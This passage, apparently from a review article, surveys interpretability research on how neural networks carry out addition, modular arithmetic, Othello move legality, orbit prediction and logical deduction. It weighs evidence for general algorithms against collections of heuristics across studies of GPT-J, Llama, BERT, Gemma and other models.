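This study found the same two pieces that determine 95 in the rotation account, a rough size and an exact last digit, even though it examined a different developer's model and didn't start from circles or assume any periods. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

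### The same neurons for sums, months and hours

Language models store the months as points on a circle of twelve. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B nevertheless uses ordinary addition, rather than moving around the circle, to find the month six months after August. In layer 18 it adds 6 to 8, August's number, to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February.

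They trained a search procedure to find the few directions in the model's vectors that carry the result, and patched only those. When the result of "6 + 8 =" is patched into a question about months, the model tends to answer February, about as often as it answers comparable questions correctly without patching. Patching a months question into an addition prompt produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, and never the name of a month. That figure includes answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, because circles whose periods divide 100 can't distinguish numbers that are 100 apart. The model answers "twenty months after October" wrongly, but patching shows that it often had the correct sum, 30. Across such failed questions, the sum was right in 63% of interventions, so many of the errors come from converting the number into a month.

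Feucht and colleagues then found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18, that write to these directions. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each cluster computes the sum on its own circle. Without the two neurons that handle parity, the model's probability shifts from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

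A neuron in a Llama model computes two values from its input, through separate channels, and multiplies them, which GPT-J's neurons cannot do. For months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons respond mainly to one number in the first channel and to the other number in the second. This study therefore comes closer to isolating the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not. For plain addition, though, both channels respond to both numbers, and their separate roles are harder to see.

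The researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size before turning them directly would change the model's answers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the interpretability company where many of the study's authors work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The researchers also did not examine how the later layers get from 14 to February.

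### Whether the Clock and the heuristics conflict

If a neuron's input follows a wave of period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 5, and the neuron becomes active only when the wave is above 0.9, where 1 is the peak, it responds only to sums ending in 5. The matching program of Nikankin and colleagues would label it a heuristic for that last digit. A neuron that follows a wave of period 100 peaking at 95, with a cut-off of 0.95, responds to sums from 90 to 100 and looks like a range heuristic. Both labels would be correct, and so would the statement that the neurons read a helix. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because one study describes what each neuron responds to, while the other describes the quantity that the neurons read and write together.

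The translation does not work for every neuron. A wave of period 100 that peaks between 150 and 180 also peaks between 50 and 80, but the range neuron in Llama3-8B has only one band. The neuron for results divisible by 8 has a period of 8, which is not one of the listed periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark remark that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B behave differently from those in GPT-J. They also find that the helix of a + b explains less of what happens at the last position in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. They suggest that the multiplying neurons could be the reason, and acknowledge that the Clock "could be one method of an ensemble".

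The bag of heuristics and the Clock differ in organisation. In a pure bag, each neuron contributes to the answer independently and no intermediate result is needed, whereas the Clock requires the middle layers to represent the sum for later layers to use. Patching supports such a representation in GPT-J. The transfer between months and sums is stronger evidence for one in Llama-3.1-8B, because a state taken from one task has the correct effect in the other. Heuristic neurons are still involved. The sum comes from clusters that each compute part of it, such as its parity or last digit, and later neurons may still turn it into an answer by overlapping rules. But a model with a reusable intermediate sum is more organised than the word "bag" implies.

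In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) contrast studies that find heuristics with studies that find digit-wise or position-specific mechanisms, and write that a unified understanding "remains open". They decoded the intermediate states of GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers, to see when the right answer appears. For sums up to 99 it appears as early as layer 26, and for larger sums only around layers 35 to 40. They note that the model may use different mechanisms for easy and hard problems, though a single mechanism that needs more layers for larger numbers would produce the same pattern.

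### Models that receive one digit at a time

The rotation account depends on the model receiving 36 as a single token. Gemma 2 9B receives a 3 and a 6, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that such a model needs an additional way to combine the digits into a number. It must also write its answer from left to right, so for 36 + 59 it has to produce the 9 of 95 before the 5.

A rough estimate of a sum is less useful when the first digit has to be written first. The sums 36 + 53 and 36 + 54 are 89 and 90, so choosing between 8 and 9 as the first digit requires the exact ones digits, not just an estimate of "about 90". Baeumel and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B has no neuron group for the ones digit when it writes the first digit. If that also holds for sums that carry, we would expect mistakes in two-digit sums to cluster where the answer is near a multiple of ten.

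Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, analysed a one-layer transformer trained only to add whole numbers of a fixed length. They identified a rare type of problem on which it does badly and explained why. The network splits addition into parallel streams, one for each digit position, and uses different algorithms for different positions. This digit-by-digit layout is closer to the column addition that children learn than anything found in Llama or GPT-J, but it may be so tidy because the network never had to learn language.

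### Which models researchers have examined

Apart from such small purpose-built networks, these accounts of arithmetic come from studies of models that are small or old compared with the leading models of 2026: GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia-6.9B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama3-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The open models were released between 2019 and 2024, and only Llama3-70B among them has more than 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024, was one of Anthropic's smaller models at the time.

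GPT-2 XL gets 8% of small sums right and none of the larger ones. GPT-NeoX-20B gets 97% of small sums and 79% of larger ones right, but at most 12% of problems that combine three numbers, such as 75 + 16 − 48. The most detailed accounts are narrower still, since the neuron-level analysis of the Clock covers only GPT-J adding two numbers below 100. Feucht and colleagues say that one cannot assume their mechanism exists outside Llama-3.1-8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that models of other sizes may learn other algorithms. Newer models also tend to write out intermediate steps before answering, while nearly all of these experiments study answers given immediately. Wider coverage is difficult partly because of the labour involved. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

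## When partial rules add up to one algorithm, and when they do not

In the clearest known case of partial rules forming an algorithm, a small network with only one task adds up many such rules in no particular order. Researchers can check a network like this on nearly every input and account for nearly every neuron it uses, which nobody can do with a language model.

### Addition modulo 113

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. A clock uses a modulus of 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. They trained it repeatedly on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems and tested it on the rest.

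The model soon answered all the training problems correctly but did badly on unseen problems, as a system with a memorised table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on those unseen problems rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The network learned a method that resembles the rotation in GPT-J. It places each number on five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle of frequency f, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × f × a / 113. The attention heads and the MLP compute the angles of a + b. The last step scores each candidate answer by how closely its angles match those of the sum.

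Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with a formula containing only five cosines, one per frequency. The loss (a measure of error) on unseen problems fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the parts of the logits that the formula left out had been making the network slightly worse. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, and removing all the others improved it a little.

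Repeating the same kind of removal on copies of the network from different stages of training explained the sudden jump. The network first memorised the training problems. The circles then formed gradually, while accuracy on unseen problems was still poor. That accuracy rose only in a third phase, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised part as noise that had drowned out the general method. So for thousands of training passes, the network contained both a lookup table and most of an algorithm, but its test results gave no sign of the algorithm.

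### Clock, Pizza and the Chinese Remainder Theorem

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that, depending on the training set-up, small networks can learn a different method of modular addition from the one Nanda and colleagues had found. They called the earlier method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. As McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, a Clock adds the two angles, whereas a Pizza averages the two points on the circle.

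A twelve-hour dial shows why averaging can work. The numbers 2 and 4 sit at 60° and 120°, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 90°, half the angle of their sum, 6. The numbers 1 and 5 also add up to 6, and their midpoint lies in the same direction. But 8 and 10, which add up to 6 on a dial, have a midpoint in the opposite direction, 270°, so later parts of the network must treat both directions as 6. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre of the dial, which has no direction. With 113 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close, and for those pairs a Pizza has to rely on its other circles.

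Zhong and colleagues even found both methods, the Clock and the Pizza, inside one network, which suggests that such networks don't learn a single algorithm. McCracken and colleagues reply that the two methods are ways of carrying out one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers that share no factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13. It guarantees that the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 together identify a number from 0 to 90. Suppose a number c in this range leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The second condition allows only 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88. These leave remainders 3, 2, 1, 0, 6, 5 and 4 when divided by 7. Each remainder occurs once, so c must be 10.

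To add 45 and 56 modulo 91, one can add their remainders for 7 (3 + 0 = 3) and for 13 (6 + 4 = 10) separately. The only number from 0 to 90 with both of these remainders is 10, which equals 101 − 91. Each remainder on its own is only a partial rule, since "remainder 3 for 7" leaves thirteen candidates. The two sums are independent and can be done in either order, but together they always give the exact answer.

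Because 113 is prime, it has no such factors, so McCracken and colleagues loosen the idea. For example, a neuron might follow a wave of frequency 11. If the modulus is 66, the wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds equally to 4, 10, 16 and so on, which all leave the same remainder when divided by 6. If the modulus is 67, six steps take the wave through 66/67 of a full turn, so the neuron responds to 10 almost as it does to 4. McCracken and colleagues use the term "approximate coset" for a set of numbers that produce nearly equal responses in a neuron, and their procedure combines several such sets to pick out the answer.

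McCracken and colleagues trained many networks, both transformers and plain MLPs, with one to four layers. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves left accuracy at 100% under a wide range of training settings, though the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated wave than the first layer did. The researchers acknowledge that any neuron following a wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, so finding the cosets adds little to finding the waves, and the unification is less impressive in that respect. The Clock and the Pizza share the final vote but still differ in how they get from two numbers to its inputs.

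### Why the wrong answers cancel

For a problem i + j modulo n, McCracken and colleagues model the score of a candidate answer k as

h(k) = Σ cos(2πf(k − i − j)/n)

with one term for each frequency f. For the right answer, k − i − j is zero or a multiple of n, so every cosine equals 1 and the score is m, the number of frequencies. Any other candidate gets a mixture of positive and negative terms.

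Take 60 + 70 modulo 113, which is 130 − 113 = 17. With the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found, and equal weight for each, three of the candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | f = 14 | f = 35 | f = 41 | f = 42 | f = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

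Each cosine sums to zero over all 113 candidates because its positive and negative values cancel. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, so the scores of the 112 wrong answers sum to −1 at each frequency, and their average total score is just under zero. A wrong answer can closely match the right one on one circle or even three, as 33 does, and no other wrong answer to this problem outscores 33. To overtake the right answer, a candidate would have to match it on every circle at once.

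How many frequencies are enough? McCracken and colleagues' Theorem 4.7 assumes that someone draws them at random. The right answer then leads every wrong one by more than δm points, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, a probability of 0.9 and a lead of half the maximum score (δ = 0.5), the numerator is 9.45 + 3.22 = 12.67 and the denominator is 0.84, so m must be more than about 15. Sixteen random frequencies, out of the 56 distinct ones available, should give the right answer a lead of more than 8 points out of 16. For a probability of one half and a lead of about 0.16m, the formula reduces to m > ln n, which is about 4.7 here. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies, which is enough to meet this weaker condition. In the table, those five give a lead of 2.4 points, which is more than 0.16m. The proof relies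 on approximations, so these thresholds are estimates.

The probability in the theorem is over the choice of frequencies, not over problems. The score h(k) depends only on how far k is from i + j, so once the frequencies are fixed, the right answer leads by the same margin for 60 + 70 as for 2 + 3, and a set that works for one problem works for all 12,769. With a prime modulus, even a single frequency would always put the right answer first, though the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1. The additional frequencies protect against small errors, as the additional circles do in GPT-J.

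The network as a whole has ordered stages, since it must place the numbers on circles before it can score anything. But the final vote is a sum, so its terms have no order, like the rules in a bag of heuristics. The vote is still an algorithm, because it is a finite procedure that determines the answer for every input in its domain. The lack of order among heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B is therefore no reason to deny that they form an algorithm.

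### Othello-GPT's local rules

Othello is a two-player board game played on 64 squares. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then become the player's. Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25.3 million parameters. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves.

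The model's input is only the list of moves so far, but simple classifiers can predict from its internal state which squares are empty, which belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent. When researchers edit that state so that the classifiers output a different board, the model's predicted moves change to fit the new board, so the model computes a board and uses it to predict moves.

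*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes how the model appears to arrive at that board. When a disc has just been played on A4 and the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 are occupied, one early neuron responds by marking B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who has just moved. This rule is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may belong to the other player, and later layers have to correct it. The rule also does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, which would need separate neurons.

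The step from the board to the legal moves looks tidier. A move to the corner A1 is legal in eighteen ways, because three lines lead out of the corner and each can hold from one to six trapped discs. Across the whole board there are 1,036 such patterns. The researchers searched the middle and later layers for neurons that detect them, and found that neurons in three layers detected about 75% of the patterns almost without error, or about 91% by a looser standard. Switching off such a neuron usually lowered the probability of the move that its patterns make legal and barely affected other moves, although neurons in the last layer made their moves less likely. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, to find neurons that follow explicit rules.

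A square is a legal move exactly when at least one of its patterns is present, so a complete set of pattern neurons would be an exact algorithm for legality, given a correct board. The model comes close, with an illegal move as its top prediction about once in 10,000 times. The researchers could not rule out that the model has a single compact procedure alongside the local rules.

It may be unfair to expect a single algorithm. A person follows an Othello game by updating the board after each move. An eight-layer transformer cannot do this over a game of up to 60 moves, because once it has computed the board after one move, it is too late for the same layers to use that board to compute the next. In the discussion of the report, one commenter argued that adding up local rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. Another suggested looking for grokking, in case longer training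 would replace the rules with something more general.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical account, uses the same network as an example of a system that learns an internal model of the game. This is compatible with the local rules, because the network uses a collection of special cases to fill in the single, coherent board that the model represents.

### Planets without a law of gravity

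In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a model's behavior on new tasks. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. Kepler could also predict orbits, using their geometric shape, and Newton later explained them with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, and r is the distance between them.

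The researchers tested whether the model had anything like Newton's law by training it a little further on examples of the force and having it predict the rest. They then used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its predictions. Five random samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none close to the real one. In one, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), the force does not depend on distance. As a control, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered the correct law from its predictions all five times.

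That control had an advantage because it received each planet's mass directly. In these simulations a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so a model that receives only positions cannot work the mass out. Vafa and colleagues compensated by giving the model two force values from each test system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it failed in the same way. Hidden masses also cannot explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

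Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model instead behaves as if it had pieced together heuristics for each task, but they did not look for those heuristics inside it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) suggests another possibility. There, transformers that could use only two steps of an orbit at a time learned quantities from Newton's account, such as force. Those that could use 100 steps learned geometric quantities from Kepler's, such as the dimensions of the ellipse, with a gradual shift between the two. Vafa and colleagues' model received long sequences, so it may have had one consistent, Keplerian way of predicting positions that did not help it predict forces. The missing law of gravity is therefore strong evidence that the model did not learn Newtonian mechanics, but much weaker evidence that it had no unified procedure for orbits.

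### What separates these cases

The procedures differ first in how much of their domain they cover. In modular addition, the vote gives the correct answer the same lead on every problem. The rules found so far in Othello-GPT leave gaps, though some of these may exist only because the search missed rules. The orbit model predicts positions very well but forces very poorly.

Coverage alone is not enough for generality, since a complete lookup table has it too. The parts of the modular network also follow a single formula, which specifies what a neuron of any new frequency should respond to and which answers it should promote. One sentence from the rules of Othello would likewise generate all 1,036 patterns, but the model's neurons show no sign of coming from a single rule. Knowing the rule for A4 does not tell a researcher what the rule for another square looks like inside the network. A description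 of the Othello model's procedure therefore has to list the cases, which makes the procedure more like a very compressed table.

Vafa and colleagues add a further test, whether what a system has learned extends correctly to new tasks. They also applied it to Othello, using their own models, which proposed legal moves nearly all the time after training. They then gave each model small sets of made-up labels, in which all move sequences leading to the same board had the same label, and checked how it labelled other sequences. The trained transformer was no better than an untrained one at giving identical boards identical labels. It also tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves, as if it had kept only the information about the board needed to determine legal moves.

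Other results in the same study are more favourable. Prior training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy at identifying which player had more discs from 75% to 96%, which would be hard to explain if the model had retained no information about the board.

Failing at a new task does not by itself show that a system lacks an algorithm. A pocket calculator's adding circuit can only add, but it still executes an algorithm for addition. The modular network solved the 70% of problems it had not seen, but these were the same kind of problem it was trained on, and a network trained to add modulo 113 cannot add modulo 114. Such failures are better evidence about which function a procedure computes than about whether a procedure exists. The Othello models may have learned a procedure for legal moves that observers mistook for one that tracks the whole board, and the orbit model may have a procedure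 for positions but none for forces.

### Whether small networks say anything about language models

A network trained only on a task with 12,769 possible inputs may be a poor guide to language models. The small network went through the same problems thousands of times, under a penalty that favoured compact solutions. Nanda and colleagues found that it did not grok without such a penalty. A language model learns arithmetic from examples scattered through ordinary text, and has to use the same neurons for many other things.

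The objection fails for the general question about algorithms, because a single counterexample of any size refutes the claim that an unordered sum of partial rules can never be an algorithm. A counterexample is also easiest to verify in a small network, where researchers can test every input.

The objection is stronger against the further claim that language models do arithmetic in this way. A partial answer is that circles also appear in GPT-J and Llama models, which learned from ordinary text. They appear in other kinds of network too. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a diffusion model (a network that generates images by removing noise) that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. The model also grokked, and it combined periodic features by the same trigonometric identities. But this network, too, had only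 one narrow task. None of these findings shows that the rules in a language model cover their domain or have a common construction, and 12,769 problems are few compared with what a language model may have to answer.

The negative results face the same difficulty. Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the force test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the positions in a simulated orbit and 10 of the 450 force values, and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and the test used only five solar systems and no further training, so the result is weak evidence about whether these models could apply Newton's law when asked to.

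## Shortcuts and rule application in logic tasks

A known procedure always solves simple logic problems, and researchers can generate as many as they like. This makes it easier to check whether a model applies rules or has only learned what the answers tend to look like.

### A deduction problem and the algorithm that solves it

Here is a small problem about a person called Alice:

- Facts: Alice is happy. Alice is calm.
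- Rules: If happy and calm, then kind. If kind, then brave. If rich, then proud. If brave and proud, then famous.
- Query: Is Alice brave?

Forward chaining applies every rule whose conditions are met, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. The first round adds "kind", the second adds "brave", and the third adds nothing, because nothing establishes that Alice is rich. The answer for "brave" is therefore true, while for "famous" it would be false because these problems treat whatever cannot be proved as false. A query's depth is the number of rounds it needs, which is 2 for "brave".

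Forward chaining is an exact algorithm for such problems. Each round either adds at least one adjective from a finite list or ends the process, and the final list contains everything that follows from the facts and rules.

### The learning-to-reason paradox

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) wrote problems like this one in a fixed template, with 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four rules per adjective, and depths from 0 to 6. They trained BERT, a 12-layer transformer that Google released in 2018, to answer the problems true or false.

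"On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data" first showed that BERT is large enough for the task by choosing its weights by hand. The first layer sorts the text into facts, rules and query, and each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. This model solved every problem up to depth 10.

They then trained BERT in the ordinary way, on problems sampled by two methods. Rule-Priority picks facts and rules at random and works out which adjectives follow. Label-Priority first decides which adjectives are true, then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in the space. The percentages of correct answers depend heavily on whether the training and test problems came from the same method:

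| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

The right answer to a problem does not depend on how someone sampled it, so neither trained model computes the correct function, although weights that compute it exist. Training on a mixture of both samples raised accuracy on both. But on a slightly altered version of Label-Priority, with more alternative proofs per problem, accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2%, where random guessing would score 50%.

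The model might instead have learned a version of forward chaining that breaks down after a few rounds. The second row of the table fits this, because accuracy falls as depth increases. In the last row, however, the model trained on Label-Priority does worst on Rule-Priority problems of depth 2 and better on deeper ones, which would not happen if its only failure were running out of rounds.

### The features BERT used, and the cost of removing them

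Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical features, which are properties of a problem that correlate with its answer without determining it. The simplest is the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable adjective unprovable, so problems with more rules are more likely to have a true answer. In the Rule-Priority sample, the answer was true for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A second feature is the number of facts, which also makes a true answer more likely as it increases. A third is the average number of adjectives per statement, counting a fact as one. It is 2 in the example about Alice, and higher values make a true answer less likely because rules with more conditions are harder to trigger.

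Guessing "true" when a problem has more rules is a heuristic in the same sense as the rules found in arithmetic neurons. To test whether BERT relied on it, the researchers built a sample in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer. The model trained on ordinary Rule-Priority problems scored 88.3% at depth 6 on this balanced sample, down from 95.5%. On Label-Priority problems of the same depth, training on the balanced sample raised accuracy from 57.3% to 68.1%, so removing this one feature helped but left most of the gap.

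Balancing discards problems until half the answers are true and half are false. Of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, only about 170 had the answer false, so balancing keeps 339. To preserve the sample's original size and spread, the researchers generated 5.6 million problems, ten times as many as they needed, and even then they balanced only problems with up to 80 rules. Going up to 110 rules would have taken about 56 million.

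Combining features makes the label easier to predict and the data harder to balance. Among Rule-Priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true. The share rises to 97.5% if the average statement length is also between 2.65 and 2.75, and to 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 rules. Half the problems in a balanced set must be false, so when only 2.5% are false, one must generate 0.5 / 0.025 = 20 times as many problems as the set will contain. For all three features together the factor is about 56, and there is no complete list of features to balance.

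This argument concerns the computation needed to filter random samples, but training data can also be built in pairs. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a method that removes one rule from a provable problem so that the query no longer follows. The method usually also adds another rule with the same conclusion but conditions that do not complete the proof. The two problems have almost identical statistics and opposite answers. Pairing takes much less computation than filtering and removes the features its designers thought to match, though the replacement rules could have a recognisable pattern of their own.

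### Valid steps, poorly chosen

Unlike BERT, which gave only a final answer, OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT wrote out proofs before answering, and Saparov and He (2022) checked every step of these proofs in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. They generated the problems from formal logic and translated each sentence of the proofs back into it, so a program could decide whether a step followed from the earlier ones.

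In one example, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, and carnivores are mammals. The task is to prove that Fae is not herbivorous. After "Fae is a carnivore", the step "Fae is a mammal" is valid but leads away from the goal.

The best model, a version of InstructGPT, worked on five-step problems with invented categories such as "wumpus". It could not have memorised anything about a wumpus, so it had to use the rules in the prompt. Of its steps, 93.2% followed strictly from what came before, and 5.9% were invalid. When a proof failed, the first departure from the correct path was most often a valid but misleading step. The longer the model stayed off the path, the less likely it was to return. When the categories were real and the statements true, the model did better and sometimes skipped steps, apparently relying on what it already knew.

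Forward chaining applies every rule it can, so it doesn't have to choose among them. A model that writes one step at a time does have to choose, and the one Saparov and He tested chose badly. Many search programs use heuristics for this kind of choice, such as which branch to explore first. As long as each step is valid, a poor choice can leave a proof unfinished but cannot prove something false. Saparov and He's results are therefore compatible with a system that applies rules correctly and uses heuristics only to select them.

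In *First Heuristic Then Rational*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) studied how language models select which facts to use in arithmetic word problems. For example, suppose Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. To find how many apples Judy has, one goes from Peggy (5) to Walter (7) to Judy (9). The sentence about Judy's mother is irrelevant, but it contains the name in the question. When the researchers added an irrelevant sentence of this kind to school maths problems, GPT-4 used it in 35.5% of cases, compared with 21.1% for an irrelevant sentence without the shared name. For PaLM 2, an older Google model, the figures were 57.9% and 18.4%.

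In the main experiment, the researchers gave each model a correct partial solution to a five-step problem and recorded whether it next picked the right sentence or a tempting irrelevant one. When the answer was still several steps away, the models typically picked the irrelevant sentence more than half the time. They picked it less often near the end, and this trend was clearest for PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues conclude that models can look ahead only a few steps and switch from heuristics to goal-directed choices as they get close to the answer.

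However, a model could produce these results without a switch. Suppose it always adds two influences, a fixed pull toward sentences with familiar names and a signal that a sentence leads to the goal, which weakens with distance from the goal. It would then choose the irrelevant sentence early in the reasoning and reject it later. Distinguishing this from a switch would require evidence from inside the models, and Aoki and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only outputs.

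Newer reasoning models write much longer solutions before answering, and results from models of 2022 to 2024 may not carry over to them.

### A circuit for syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied the internal computations of GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, as it completed arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They counted an answer as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B.

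Activation patching revealed a kind of error correction. Early attention heads raise the score of B because the prompt contains "All A are B". A head in layer 11 then lowers that score because B occurs twice, and later heads move C to the final position. Running only these heads, with the others fixed at their average activations, fully restored performance on arguments made of letters, and also when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers or changed "All ... are" to "Each ... is".

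The circuit was less reliable with real words. It did well when the premises were true, but running it alone did not restore the model's performance on premises such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond". Replacing the subject of the argument, which should not affect the choice between B and C, had almost no average effect with letters but a clear effect with words. People also judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion, and *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports the same belief bias in most of the models tested.

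The model reached 60% accuracy on only four of the fifteen valid forms of syllogism that Kim and colleagues tested, and on these four the circuit was both necessary and sufficient. On the hardest form it chose correctly 4% of the time, far worse than guessing between the two terms. The researchers say the mechanism differs from how human experts systematically apply abstract rules. It lowers the score of whichever term appears twice, which is closer to a cue than to a rule of logic. By itself, it would also complete the invalid argument "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C. The tests included only valid forms, so they could not reveal this mistake.

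### Four groups of heads for an if-then problem

*A Implies B* (2024) examined larger models, Mistral-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B, on problems with more than one rule. A typical prompt gives two rules (A or B implies C, and D implies E) and the truth values of A, B and D, and the model must find the truth value of C. The model answers with a short proof, and the analysis focuses on the proof's first word, which is "A" if A is the fact that makes C true.

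In Gemma 2 9B, four groups of attention heads work in sequence. The first finds the rule the question is about, and its main head places over 85% of its attention on the conclusion of that rule. The second group moves this information to the end of the prompt, the third looks up the relevant facts, and the fourth selects the answer. Thirteen heads in total recovered 94% of the difference in logits between the right answer and the answer to a different question. Leaving out the group that looks up facts reduced this to 17%, and leaving out any other group made the model favour the answer to the other question. Swapping the order of the two rules changed how the heads that find the rule behaved, as their description predicts.

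The model does little with the rules until it reaches the question. It then works back from the question to a rule and from the rule to the facts. This is called backward chaining, the reverse of forward chaining. The problem needs only one backward step, so the result does not show whether the heads could repeat the process for a longer chain.

On "or" problems alone, Gemma 2 9B reached 83% accuracy and Mistral-7B reached 70%. Small three-layer transformers trained on this task were nearly perfect, but their stages were less distinct. A model can therefore get the answers right without clearly separated stages, although the BERT results are a reason not to infer too much from near-perfect accuracy on the kind of problems a model was trained on.

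### Stages across eleven rules and four models

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) covered more kinds of logic and a newer model family in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on eleven laws of propositional logic, such as De Morgan's laws. A one-step prompt reads "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", and the model must answer True or False immediately. In two-step prompts, the model must first work out an intermediate value.

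The main measure is the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. If a model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, the difference is 0.8. An intervention that makes both 0.5 reduces the difference to 0, a shift of −0.8.

In one set of experiments, researchers replaced the attention and MLP outputs for one part of the prompt, in one layer, with an average over the prompt. Disrupting the facts did the most harm in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers, and the question in late layers. These ranges overlap, but their order was the same in all four models and stayed the same when the researchers put the expression before the facts. The models therefore do not simply process the parts in the order they appear.

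The researchers also patched individual positions, using pairs of prompts that differ in one truth value, such as "B is False" and "B is True". The effect started at the truth value, moved to the end of the expression in the middle layers, and finished at the end of the question. Any mechanism, including a collection of learned heuristics, would show the same start and end points, because in the first layer the two prompts differ only at the changed word, and the model reads its answer from the last position. The path between those points is more informative. When the expression comes first, the effect passes from a fact's truth value to the place where the facts name its variable, which the researchers interpret as the model looking up the variable's value. They call this lookup universal, but they report that it is clearest in Qwen3, weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral.

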